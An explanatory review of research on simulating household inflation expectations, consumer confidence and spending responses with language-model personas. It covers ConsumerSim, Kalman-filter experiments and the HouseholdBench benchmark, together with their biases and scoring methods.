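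People also give too much weight to food, which they buy every week. Across two decades of the Bank's survey, average backcasts were about 0.3 points higher for each one-point rise in food inflation, nearly twice food's share. The model's answers showed the same bias more than twice as strongly. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from changes in the national average over time, when many other things were also changing.

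The three categories also interact, so Anesti and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each category adds to the answer across every combination with the others. By this measure, food and restaurants added 6.2 points to the simulated backcast, energy 2.8 and everything else 1.8. Multiplying each category's inflation by its share of spending gives about 2.4, 3.6 and 3.9 points respectively.

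The adjustments exposed other problems. If inflation in every category rises by one point, overall inflation also rises by one point, but the model's responses add up to 1.6 points. Its answers did not change with inflation in the "everything else" category between 0% and 2%, but responded steadily above 2%, for no apparent reason. At very high rates of food inflation, its backcast stopped rising consistently and sometimes fell as food inflation increased. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent understanding of inflation, even where its averages and the differences between groups look right.

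Its longer-term forecasts were also too high. Real respondents expected inflation to average 5.1% in one year but only 3.8% in two years and 3.9% in five. Simulated respondents gave 6.3%, 5.7% and 5.4%. A central bank most wants to know whether people expect high inflation to pass, and the simulated answers would have wrongly suggested that they didn't.

### Indonesian households and other simulated samples

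Bank Indonesia had a more practical reason to try simulation, because it stopped its household survey of inflation expectations in 2020. Utama, Andina and Oktavia, in *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, created 5,400 personas, 180 for each quarter from early 2018 to mid-2025. Besides the usual characteristics, the personas had scores for financial literacy, exposure to economic news and attitude to risk. GPT-4.1 mini gave an inflation forecast for each persona before and after an information treatment.

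Simulated households shown a summary of the Bank's whole policy gave forecasts 1.3 points lower than the control group's. The reduction was 1.0 points for those shown current inflation, 1.0 for the Bank's inflation target, 0.5 for its interest-rate decision and 0.4 for a news summary. No Indonesian experiment with real people tests these figures. Where the simulation overlaps with the old survey, the simulated forecasts were steadier than the real ones. The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the inflation target has the largest effect in the results table and the news summary has none, although the policy summary still ranks first in the accompanying text.

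The Indonesian groups differed little in how much they revised their forecasts, and income and spending had no significant effect. Revisions differed by 0.15 points between city dwellers and rural people, and by 0.06 between men and women. These differences don't show who started with higher forecasts, since a person can start with a high forecast without revising it much. Utama and colleagues calculated the financial literacy score from education and income, so its effect on revisions partly reflects how they built the personas.

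Zarifhonarvar ran 7,580 personas from the New York Fed's survey through several models. Before any information treatment, the gaps in one-year inflation forecasts depended heavily on the model.

| Gap, in points | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000, minus over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| High school, minus college | 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
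| Women, minus men | 0.07 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The simulated respondents also gave too much weight to new information. When Zarifhonarvar told them the current inflation rate and gave them short-run and long-run forecasts, GPT-4.1 put a weight of about 0.88 on the news and 0.12 on its first forecast. Studies of professional forecasters find weights on news between 0.10 and 0.40. Information about mortgage rates had little effect on most models, although it had changed real households' forecasts in an earlier experiment. A central bank that tested its announcements on simulated households could easily overestimate how well they would work.

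Llama's control group received no news, yet a one-point difference between two respondents' first forecasts shrank to 0.07 points when they forecast again moments later. Part of this may be because respondents gave probabilities the first time and a single number the second. But differences that mostly disappear within one interview are unlikely to last a year.

Lin and colleagues gave simulated households a person's earlier expectations, along with personal characteristics and posts from the social network X. They reran an experiment on hypothetical economic shocks and another on house prices, and predicted answers to the 2025 Michigan survey. When they removed one component at a time, they found that earlier expectations mattered most for matching the distribution of people's answers, while personal characteristics and social media posts mattered more for making the reasoning resemble people's.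 They present the method as a supplement to human surveys, which supply the earlier expectations.

### Why some studies find human-like group gaps

Zarifhonarvar describes demographic patterns that mirror human surveys, while Rillo calls the same kind of pattern an order of magnitude too small. Much of the disagreement arises because Zarifhonarvar is describing the direction of the gaps between groups and Rillo their size. Zarifhonarvar's Claude and GPT-4.1 respondents put income, education and sex groups in the right order, but even Claude's gaps by income and education are only about a quarter of those in Rillo's data from real respondents, and GPT-4.1's are less than a tenth. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Zarifhonarvar calculated forecasts from probabilities, which limits extreme answers, while Rillo's figures come from single-number forecasts. With thousands of personas,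 a gap of a tenth of a point can also be statistically significant but too small to matter.

In the Bank of England results, by contrast, the simulated income gaps are nearly the right size as well as in the right direction. One reason is that the human gaps were smaller. The New York Fed's respondents can type any number, but the Bank's highest answer option is a rise of more than 15%, which Anesti and colleagues count as 15.5%. The largest income gap among the Bank's human respondents is 1.2 points, against 2.5 in the New York Fed's panel, so a model that never gives extreme answers can match it more closely.

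The prompts differed as well. Rillo's personas received a random local news story each month, whereas the Bank's received exact inflation rates for food and energy. A model can connect those rates with a low income because its training data includes many articles about poor families and heating bills. Every persona received the same price information, yet adding it nearly doubled the spread of simulated one-year forecasts, from 1.1 to 2.1 points, so its effect must have depended on the persona. Anesti and colleagues don't report the group gaps without price information, so how much it contributed to those gaps is unknown.

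The model matters too. When Zarifhonarvar gave different models identical personas, the income gap ranged from 0.67 points with Claude to −0.18 with Llama. GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to the real size of the gap, though it is the oldest model in these studies. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time. A useful test would run the Bank's personas through a current model four times, with and without the price information, and with and without the limit on high answers. Leakage would matter less here than in a forecast, because the test compares the four versions with one another.

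## Giving simulated households a shock to petrol prices, share prices or income

The Bank of England's economists gave every persona the same price figures and left the model to infer which households would suffer most. The designers of ConsumerSim, which simulates consumer confidence, instead tell each simulated household which prices matter to it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* describes American, European and Japanese versions. The American version uses real survey records, which allows stricter tests of who reacts to what.

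### How ConsumerSim builds a household

The American version forecasts the University of Michigan's sentiment index, which combines answers to five questions. They ask whether the household's finances have improved, whether they will improve, how business will fare over the next year and over the next five years, and whether this is a good time to buy large household goods. Each persona is based on a real respondent to the Michigan survey who was interviewed at least a year earlier. It lists ten traits, including income, education, party and whether the person owns a home or shares, and it starts from the person's old answers to the five questions. Each month's simulation uses about 1,750 personas.

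An exposure layer then adds short descriptions of how the economy affects a household with a given trait, for example that share prices change a shareholder's wealth or that the cost of essentials weighs on a low earner's budget. It also adds figures that match the persona's exposure. Shareholders see the past month's share returns, homeowners see mortgage rates and house prices, renters see rents, and low and middle earners see grocery and petrol inflation. Sex, marital status and number of children appear as plain facts, without descriptions or figures.

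As in the European and Japanese versions, the model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, compares two undated snapshots of the economy. For each question, it indicates which snapshot looks better for the household and whether the difference is large, small or absent. Real people usually repeat last month's answer, so the program lets only some households act on the comparison. A large difference gives a household a 30% chance of changing its answer, and a small one about 2%.

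Suppose 40% of households are neutral about business over the next year, and the model's output is a large worsening for all of them. About 30% of these households then turn pessimistic on that question, which is 12% of all households (0.3 × 40). Michigan's formula divides this 12-point change by 6.76, so this question alone lowers the index by 1.8 points.

### Five shocks and 144 personas

ConsumerSim also includes a controlled test with 144 personas, covering every combination of three party positions, three income levels, two education levels, share ownership, home ownership and sex, so that no trait was linked to any other. The test compared a neutral snapshot with one in which a single thing had changed. Each comparison was run twice, once with a bare version that had only demographic facts and a shared snapshot, and once with the full version, which had the exposure layer.

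The scores below run from −100 to +100 and measure how strongly the answers moved, so they are not points on the sentiment index. A negative gap means the first group became gloomier than the second.

| Shock | Average, bare | Average, full | Groups compared | Gap, bare | Gap, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol rises from $3.30 to $5.20 a gallon | −58 | −64 | Low and high income | −16 | −50 |
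| Share prices fall 20% | −39 | −39 | Shareholders and others | −14 | −57 |
| Unemployment rises from 4.1% to 6.8% | −41 | −44 | No degree and degree | −2 | −16 |
| Mortgage rates rise from 6.5% to 8.8% | −49 | −37 | Homeowners and renters | −11 | −46 |
| The presidency changes party, economy unchanged | 0 | 0 | Democrats and Republicans | +13 | +18 |

Every gap is in the direction textbook economics predicts, and in four of the five tests the gap is clear even in the bare version. The exception is the unemployment test, where the education gap in the bare version is about as small as the gap between men and women.

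The exposure layer changes which personas become gloomy but, except after the mortgage shock, hardly changes how gloomy they become on average. Half the personas own shares, so the averages and gaps imply that, after the market fall, the layer moved shareholders' score from −46 to −68 and everyone else's from −32 to −10. The layer also widened the gap after the mortgage shock, mostly because renters nearly stopped reacting.

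Sex was the control because the designers gave it no economic description. Men and women differed by up to 2.8 points in the bare version, and by less than 1 point in all five tests of the full version. So the layer sharpened the intended differences without adding a difference between the sexes. But this doesn't show that the intended differences are the right size, because no real people faced these five shocks one at a time.

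### Who put the differences there

A sceptic can fairly object that the designers built these differences into the simulation. They decided that share ownership matters, explained why, and showed share returns only to shareholders. The 57-point gap between shareholders and others therefore shows that GPT-6 Luna follows its prompt, but is only weak evidence about real shareholders.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give a reason to expect the effects of written shocks to be too large. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at different prices. When the prompt gave only the product and its price, the model inferred from a higher price that the product had also cost more last time and that rival products cost more. Simulated demand rose with price before it fell, while nearly 1,000 real people became less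 willing to buy as prices rose. Adding details to the prompt reduces this problem, but the model then gives those details more weight than a shopper would. A simulated shareholder told about a change in share prices just before answering may likewise react more than a real one who hasn't checked their account for months.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, which improved results for every model they tested. ConsumerSim's paired snapshots partly do this by showing the model the economy before and after the change, with everything else listed and held fixed. This addresses the problem of the model inventing background details, but not the extra weight it gives to whatever the designers chose to mention.

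The best argument for the layer is that it makes the simulation match real people more closely. For 20 eventful months, ConsumerSim compares how each gap between groups changed in the simulation with how it changed among real respondents to the Michigan survey. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of changes.

| Contents of the persona | Party | Share ownership | Education | Income |
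|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts and a shared snapshot | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus figures matched to the household | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus descriptions of exposure | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

On its own, the model reproduced some of the differences by party and share ownership but almost none of those by education and income, so nearly everything the full system gets right on education and income comes from the layer. Even with the layer, the income correlation is weak, and with 20 months of data, 0.21 could easily be chance. The paper's abstract describes these differences as something that "emerges from household identity and is sharpened by economic exposure", which is fair for party and shares but too generous for education and income.

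The designers also tuned part of the updating rule to the group gaps. The rule strengthens a change when households of the same party and income level agree on its direction, and the designers chose its settings partly because those settings made the simulated gaps match Michigan's during a development period that ended in 2022. A cleaner test of the layer would swap its descriptions, for instance by telling renters that mortgage rates affect them and homeowners that rents do. The gap would reverse if the descriptions were producing it, but homeowners would still react more if the model were using some knowledge of its own.

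### How well ConsumerSim fits real confidence data

From July 2014 to September 2026, ConsumerSim's forecasts had a correlation of 0.975 with the Michigan index. Repeating last month's figure gives 0.967 because the index moves slowly, and ConsumerSim also starts from last month's figure. The correlation between forecast and actual monthly changes is a better test. It was 0.48 for ConsumerSim and 0.37 for the same model when it forecast the index directly, without simulated households.

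ConsumerSim's advantage in the United States shrinks after the development period. From 2023 onwards, its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 3.99 points, against 4.03 for a standard statistical model that uses only the index's past values. Among the ten largest monthly moves, ConsumerSim was the most accurate of eight forecasters in all six before 2023, but in only one of the four later ones. It did better abroad, where its errors after 2022 were about 13% smaller than the best alternative's in both the European Union and Japan.

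Memory could also help the simulation, since GPT-6 Luna named the exact month from an undated snapshot 81% of the time. The designers respond that ConsumerSim improved most on the baseline of repeating last month's figure in months whose index the model could not recall. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement on the national index does not come from memory. It is weaker evidence for gaps between groups, because a model that recognises November 2020 may also recall how Democrats and Republicans reacted to the election.

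A new survey avoids this problem because it took place after the model's training data ended. The designers interviewed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026, and predicted how answers would change using only the first interview and public news. The period included midterm elections and a fall in share prices. Across 14 pairs of groups, the predicted and actual changes in the gap between the groups had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three pairs that compared political parties. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it is hard to explain as the model remembering its training data.

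The predicted sizes were less accurate. Democrats gained 11.2 points on Republicans, while ConsumerSim predicted 18.3. Shareholders lost 5.2 points relative to others, against a predicted 7.8. Both overestimates fit Gui and Toubia's argument, since the layer describes party and share ownership explicitly. Men lost 5.3 points relative to women, and ConsumerSim predicted 3.6 even though it gives sex no description. Men in this panel were more likely to own shares, so the simulation got part of the difference from traits more common among men. The 144 personas could not show this because their design removes such links between traits.

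Predictions for individuals were poor. Among people who began with the same sentiment, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.089, so the predictions explained less than 1% of the variation. The correlation was almost zero among people who followed economic news less than once a week. Adding details such as optimism and savings lowered ConsumerSim's correlation to 0.040. Such details raised the correlation for a regression fitted to the real outcomes from 0.034 to 0.168, so they were informative, but the language model used them poorly.

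### What real petrol and share-price shocks did

The price of petrol in the US rose from $3.06 a gallon in February 2026 to $4.65 in May, after war with Iran disrupted oil supplies. The San Francisco Fed's *Consumer Vibe Check* (2026) follows the same people in the New York Fed's panel from 2013 to 2025, so it doesn't cover how this increase affected beliefs. When people raised their forecast of petrol price growth by 10 percentage points, their inflation forecast rose by 0.38 percentage points if they earned under $50,000 and by 0.12 if they earned over $100,000.

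Low earners therefore reacted about three times as strongly as high earners. In the test with 144 personas, the ratio was about 2.3 with the exposure layer and 1.3 without it, assuming that the middle third lay halfway between the others. The comparison is rough because one measure concerns inflation and the other general gloom, but it suggests that the model alone understates a real difference and that the layer restores much of it.

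Real shocks don't arrive one at a time, though. *Sentiment falls amid Iran conflict, soaring gas prices* (University of Michigan, 2026) reported that people with middle and higher incomes and those with shares lost the most confidence in March 2026, because petrol prices and financial markets were both hurting them. A forecaster who used only the single-shock test would have picked the wrong households that month. The expected pattern appeared only in May, when *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (University of Michigan, 2026) reported especially large falls among people with lower incomes and people without degrees.

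ConsumerSim's layer also misses some real differences. *Gas Prices and Consumer Sentiment*, by Binder and Makridis, used Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017 and found that petrol prices had a 50% stronger effect on people born before 1965 than on younger people. Binder and Makridis attribute this to memories of the 1970s oil crises. The layer links age to retirement and layoffs but doesn't mention past oil crises. *Stuck in the Seventies* (Binder and Makridis, 2022) reports that among younger people, college graduates reacted more than others. In ConsumerSim, personas without degrees reacted slightly more to petrol prices than those with degrees.

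A persona that records only whether someone owns shares will probably make small shareholders react too much to a change in share prices. About two-thirds of American households owned shares in 2023, some with a few thousand dollars' worth and others with a million. The University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence rises as gas prices ease; remains below pre-Iran readings* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 28% of people in the top third of holdings mentioned asset values as a help to their finances, compared with 8% in the middle third and 4% in the bottom third. Hsu (2023), in *Stock Ownership and Stock Price Expectations*, reports that owners' and non-owners' sentiment converged as markets fell in 2022, which matches the direction of the simulated effect. But their sentiment then recovered almost identically.

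### Weighing personal news against national news

All of ConsumerSim's shocks are public events. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, changed a household's own income as well. They analysed the answers with a Kalman filter, a rule that engineers use to update an estimate as new measurements arrive:

> new forecast = old forecast + K × (news − old forecast)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the weight K is larger when the news is more reliable. If a household expects its income to grow by 3%, the news points to 5%, and K is 0.4, the new forecast is 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8%. With two pieces of news, each has its own K, and the new forecast is an average of the old forecast and the two pieces of news, with weights that add up to one.

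Wang and Liu's behavioural version relaxes this requirement and lets the two pieces of news interact. They estimated:

> new forecast = a × old forecast + b × personal news + c × national news + d × personal news × national news

For them, a rational forecaster has weights a, b and c that add up to one, and d equal to zero.

One persona was a 35-year-old managing a household's finances, and the other was a company's chief executive. Each started out expecting 3% growth in household income or company profit. It then received two updates, one about the household's income or the company's performance and one about national output, each either +5% or −5%. Wang and Liu ran each of the four combinations 30 times for each persona on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, for 720 runs in all. The table gives the estimated weights for these models, which are now old.

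| Persona and model | Old forecast (a) | Own news (b) | National news (c) | Interaction (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Household, Gemini 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Household, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Chief executive, GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Chief executive, Gemini 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Chief executive, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

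When the personal and national news agreed, the forecasts moved in the textbook direction. Good news on both raised GPT-4o's household forecast from 3% to 7.0%, and bad news on both lowered it to −5.0%. When the news conflicted, the forecast was 2.4% with good personal news and 1.3% with bad personal news, so the household's own income had slightly more influence than the national news. Chief executives gave national news more weight than households did. But the prompts told both personas to follow national growth and explained why it mattered, so these results face the same objection as ConsumerSim.

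Wang and Liu conclude that the models are irrational, because the weights add up to far more than one (1.67 for GPT-4o's simulated household). Ambiguous wording could be a simpler explanation. An update of "+5%" could mean that income will grow by 5%, in which case a sensible forecast lies between 3% and 5%, or that it will grow by 5 points more than expected, in which case a sensible forecast could be as high as 8%. The chief executive simulated by DeepSeek answered exactly 8% in all 30 runs with two pieces of good news, which suggests that the model was adding 5 to 3.

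Wang and Liu's attempt to train the bias away supports this explanation. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from a rational filter that gives personal news a weight of 0.4 and national news a weight of 0.2. With two pieces of good news, the trained household answered 6%, which is 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5. The same sum gives 4% and 2% for the two conflicting cases, which were exactly the model's answers. They treat the remaining excess in the weights as leftover bias, but the model seems to have learned a sensible rule in which 5% is a surprise on top of the old forecast.

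The interaction term's negative coefficient, d, can also be read as dampening good news and amplifying bad news. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a negative d lowers the forecast further when both pieces of news are bad. Wang and Liu instead take the negative sign to mean that two pieces of news weaken each other. Bad news moved the average forecast more than good news in all six rows of the table, which is the most reliable pattern in the experiment. Similarly, the San Francisco Fed found that people's inflation forecasts rose when they expected petrol prices to rise but barely fell when they expected them to fall.

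No real people answered Wang and Liu's questions, so there is no way to tell whether the weights are realistic. The equal size of the shocks makes the weights even harder to judge, because a 5% fall in a household's income is fairly common but a 5% fall in national output would be a severe recession.

### Whether personal bad news spills over

Neither experiment tests whether a personal setback makes a simulated household more pessimistic about unrelated things, as it did among the Danes whose inflation forecasts followed their own pay. Wang and Liu change the household's income but ask only about its future income. ConsumerSim measures views of the national economy, but the household's own circumstances don't change between the two snapshots.

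Both designs could easily include the test. Wang and Liu would need to add a question about consumer prices and a version of the prompt without national news. The Danish estimate implies that a 5% fall in income should raise the inflation forecast by only about 0.03 points, so a model that raised it by half a point would overstate the effect more than tenfold. ConsumerSim's designers asked the real respondents in their autumn survey about income changes and major events at each follow-up. They could add these changes and events to the personas and check whether the simulated answers about national business conditions move as the real ones did. Huang and colleagues have already compared models with real households after one such event, job loss.

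## Predicting what real households said after income changes and job loss

The job-loss comparison by Huang and colleagues is part of HouseholdBench, which tests how well thirteen language models predict what real American households later reported. Each prompt describes an actual household, rather than a persona like those in ConsumerSim's five shocks and in Wang and Liu's experiment, and each prediction is judged against that household's own answer.

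### Six surveys and 32 tasks

The data come from six public surveys, including those by Michigan and the New York Fed. The Consumer Expenditure Survey records what households spend, the Current Population Survey records each month whether people have work, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed the same American families since 1968. Census samples cover people who moved home.

Huang and colleagues turned these records into 32 prediction tasks. The answer is a number in 18 of them (such as spending in dollars), a category in nine (such as employed or unemployed), and probabilities in five (such as the chance of losing a job). Each prompt, like the one for the 62-year-old man in the West, gives the household's traits, usually some of its history, and recent economic figures.

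More than half the tasks stop there. The other fourteen add an event or a policy, and nine of those concern a change in the household's circumstances or a surprise about prices.

| Event in the prompt | What the model predicts | No-change guess | Survey years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Food spending the following year | Food spending before the loss | 1968–1992 |
| Partner's job loss | Own working hours and pay, that year and the next | Hours and pay before the loss | 1968–1992 |
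| Job loss followed by a new job | Weekly pay now | Weekly pay in the old job | 1984–2024 |
| Job loss in the past few years | Employed, unemployed or out of the labour force | Employed | 1984–2024 |
| 2001 tax rebate | Spending over three months | Spending over the previous three months | 2001–2002 |
| 2008 stimulus payment | Spending over three months | Spending over the previous three months | 2007–2009 |
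| State rules on how long unemployment benefits last | Work status next month | Still unemployed | 2008–2014 |
| Hypothetical 10% rise or fall in income | Share of the gain spent, and share of the loss met by spending less | Zero for both | 2015 onwards |
| Prices rising faster or slower than the person forecast | Inflation forecasts in the twelfth monthly interview | Forecasts in the first interview | 2014 onwards |

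The job-loss task also includes households in which no one lost a job, and their prompts include this fact. Huang and colleagues scored the models on at most 200 observations per task.

### The scores and the two rivals

To show that they add anything, language models have to predict better than a guess that nothing will change. That guess is a fairly strong benchmark because households mostly carry on as before, and economists have long used it to judge forecasts.

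The stronger comparison method is a set of gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method. A decision tree sorts households by simple questions, such as whether they spent more than $5,000 last quarter, and makes one prediction for each resulting group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. Huang and colleagues trained a separate set of trees for each task on up to 400,000 real records containing the same facts as the prompts, while the language models had no such training.

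For numerical answers, the score is a relative error:

> relative error = sum of the model's absolute errors ÷ sum of the no-change guess's absolute errors

Suppose one household spent $8,000 on food last year and $7,000 this year after a job loss, while another, with no job loss, went from $5,000 to $5,200. Guessing that neither household's spending changes gives errors of $1,000 and $200, or $1,200 in total. A model that predicts $7,750 and $5,500 is off by $750 and $300, or $1,050 in total, so its relative error is 1,050/1,200, or 0.875. This is below 1, so the model beats the no-change guess, but it predicted only a quarter of the drop that followed the job loss.

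Categories need a different measure. For each category, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that category that were right, and recall is the share of the people really in that category whom the model identified. The two combine into one number:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The benchmark scores models by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories with equal weight, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common outcome right. Higher scores are better.

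For probabilities, the score is the total variation distance:

> distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between predicted and reported probabilities

The distance is 0 when the model's prediction matches the person's answer exactly. If someone puts the chance of losing their job at 40% and the model predicts 45%, the two estimates differ by 5 points for losing the job and 5 points for keeping it, so the distance is 0.05.

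### Results across all the tasks

The trees came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Predictor | Relative error, numbers (lower is better) | Macro-F1, categories (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.811 | 0.432 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 | 0.399 |
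| No-change guess | 1.000 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 0.346 |

Huang and colleagues also ranked every predictor on each task. Across all 32 tasks, the trees had an average rank of 3.4 and Fable 5.1 had 3.8, a difference that could be sampling error. That is impressive for a model with no training on the tasks, though the trees were clearly more accurate on numbers. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse, and Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate on numbers than assuming that nothing changes.

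No model, including the tree-based ones, beat the no-change guess on probabilities. On the four probability tasks without an added event, 26.9% of people's answers exactly matched the ones they had given a month earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than the no-change guess when people had changed their answers, but this gain was smaller than the accuracy they lost by predicting changes for people whose answers stayed the same. Beliefs in the New York Fed's panel were so persistent that even models given the previous month's answers predicted too much change.

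Memorisation probably doesn't explain these results. Huang and colleagues set aside all data released after 16 February 2026, by which time most of the models' training data had ended. Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so they also scored it on 454 observations from nine tasks, all released in July or later. Neither check showed a large, systematic change in errors on numerical answers. This may be because individual survey records rarely appear in the text that models learn from.

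However, the check covers few of the events. At least nine of the fourteen event tasks use only data collected before 2025, and several copy the design of well-known economics papers, including studies of the 2001 rebates and the 2008 payments. A model trained on those papers could reproduce how much households spent on average without having been trained on any household's record.

### Whether the models predict responses to events

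On the ten event tasks with numerical answers, Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than that of the no-change guess, compared with 10.5% lower on the eight ordinary tasks. The trees reduced error by more, about 21% on event tasks and 16% on ordinary ones. Fable 5.1 was therefore slightly weaker relative to the trees when something had happened to the household, so its larger reduction on event tasks is weak evidence that it understands how people react to events.

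The no-change guess is also a weak baseline on some event tasks. One 28-year-old in the New York Fed's panel forecast 12.4% inflation. The model was then told that prices had risen only 2.0% over the next eleven months, when the forecast implied 11.3%. The respondent's new forecast was 5.1%, while the no-change guess was still 12.4%. A model could beat that guess without using the news about prices, because people who give an extreme answer once usually give a milder one later.

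Huang and colleagues found that the models overestimated households' reported responses most on the event tasks. Rillo and Zarifhonarvar found that the gaps between simulated groups were too small, so a simulation can make its respondents too alike and still exaggerate how they react. The exaggeration is clearest in the question about a 10% change in income.

### What a household does with 10% more income

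The New York Fed asks people to suppose their household will have 10% more income next year than they now expect. The median household says it would spend or donate 5% of the extra money. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted between 30% and 40%.

For a household earning $60,000, the gain is $6,000 a year. The median answer differs from the average share, which was 17.2% in December 2018 and had been very stable since 2015, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Introducing the SCE Household Spending Survey* (2019).

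| | Spent or donated | Saved or used to repay debt |
|---|---|---|
| Median household (5%) | $300 | $5,700 |
| Average across households (17.2%) | $1,032 | $4,968 |
| Leading models (30% to 40%) | $1,800 to $2,400 | $3,600 to $4,200 |

The models predict six to eight times as much spending as the median household reports, but only about twice the average. They are therefore very inaccurate for simulating a typical family. A government estimating how much a million such households would add to spending needs the average, and the models would lead it to expect $1.8 to $2.4 billion instead of about $1.0 billion, which is still a serious error. The average has since fallen slightly, to 16.0% in December 2023, according to the New York Fed's *Household Survey Shows Reported and Expected Household Spending Growth Continue to Moderate* (2024).

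The wording may account for some of the gap. Real respondents first choose among seven options, three of which involve spending nothing: saving the whole gain, using it all to repay debts, or splitting it between the two. The question in the HouseholdBench prompt is only how much of the gain the household would spend or donate, with no mention of saving or debt. Huang and colleagues also describe the change as permanent, but that word appears in neither the survey question nor the prompt. In economic theory, people should spend most of a permanent rise and save most of a temporary one, so the two readings should lead to very different answers.

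In the 2018 survey, people said they would meet 75.4% of a 10% fall in income by cutting spending, 20.1% by saving less and 4.5% by borrowing. The $60,000 household would therefore cut its spending by about $4,500 after losing $6,000, but raise it by only about $1,000 after gaining the same amount.

This difference affects the scoring because the no-change guess is zero for both questions. On the loss question, guessing zero is off by 75 points on average, so almost any sensible answer beats it. On the gain question, it is off by only 17.2 points on average. A model that answered 35% for every household on the gain question would be off by at least 17.8 points (35 − 17.2), slightly worse than guessing zero. A model could therefore have an excellent pooled score while doing worse than the no-change guess on the gain question.

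In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used the seven options themselves. They gave eight language models personas for 1,000 respondents from 2020 to 2024, each listing basic facts such as age, education, employment and income bracket. They also tested ten decision models, a new kind of AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

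Their measure of fit compares the share of people choosing each option in the survey and in the simulation:

> divergence = sum over options of real share × log₂(real share ÷ simulated share)

The score is 0 when the simulated and real shares match, and it becomes large when the simulation almost never gives an answer that many real people give. Giving each option an equal share, which takes no knowledge of people, scores 0.66. Six of the eight language models did worse, scoring between about 1.2 and 2.5, although they matched people's most common answers about as well as the decision models did. The other two, GLM Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, scored about 0.55, and the four leading decision models scored between about 0.24 and 0.43.

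A model that assigns probabilities can recover much of the variety in real answers to this question. But Saxena and colleagues compared the pooled answers of all 1,000 personas, so their results show that the model predicted roughly the right number of households that would save everything, but not whether it identified the right ones. Age and income wouldn't help much in identifying them. In the 2018 survey, households earning under $50,000 said they would spend 18.4% of the gain, compared with 15.7% for those earning over $100,000, so most of the variation is among households with similar incomes.

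### Unemployed workers who never find a job

In another HouseholdBench task, the model is told that someone is unemployed and predicts their work status a month later. About half of the real workers were still unemployed, but the three leading models predicted continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of the workers.

The models also missed every worker who had left the labour force, meaning those who had no job and were not, by the survey's definition, actively looking for one. They did the same in the task that adds state rules on unemployment benefits. GPT-6 Astra defaulted to the most common answer more than the other models, giving it for every person in five of the nine category tasks.

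This prediction may be sensible for any one worker. If half of similar workers stay unemployed, a quarter find work and a quarter stop looking, "unemployed" is the best single guess. But the guesses are misleading when added up. Out of 200 unemployed people, about 100 would really change status within a month, while the models' predictions imply between 0 and 12. If every month worked the same way, unemployment would last two months on average in reality and at least 17 months in the simulation. An economist using these simulated households to study a recession would greatly overestimate how long people stay unemployed after a layoff.

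Macro-F1 does penalise this. A model that always answers "unemployed" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that category, which gives an F1 of 0.67, but it scores 0 for the other two categories, so its macro-F1 is 0.22.

Saxena and colleagues saw a similar all-or-nothing pattern in job choices. They reran a field experiment in which call centre applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap widened, real applicants moved gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched almost all at once. The leading decision models matched this gradual shift more closely. Asking a model for the probability of each work status, rather than for a single status, might similarly correct much of the unemployment result.

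### How a good score can hide a missing response

Simulated households can have a low average error even if they barely differ from one another, because events explain little of the variation in real households' answers. In one of the benchmark's examples, a 66-year-old woman in the rural Midwest spent $4,994 in one quarter and $3,802 in the next, even though she received a $600 stimulus payment in each. Ordinary changes in spending of this size hide any effect of the payment.

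Suppose that households spend $100 of a $300 rebate within three months, and that a well-informed prediction of their spending is still wrong by $600 on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that ignored the rebate would be wrong by about $605, which is less than 1% worse, even though it missed the whole response.

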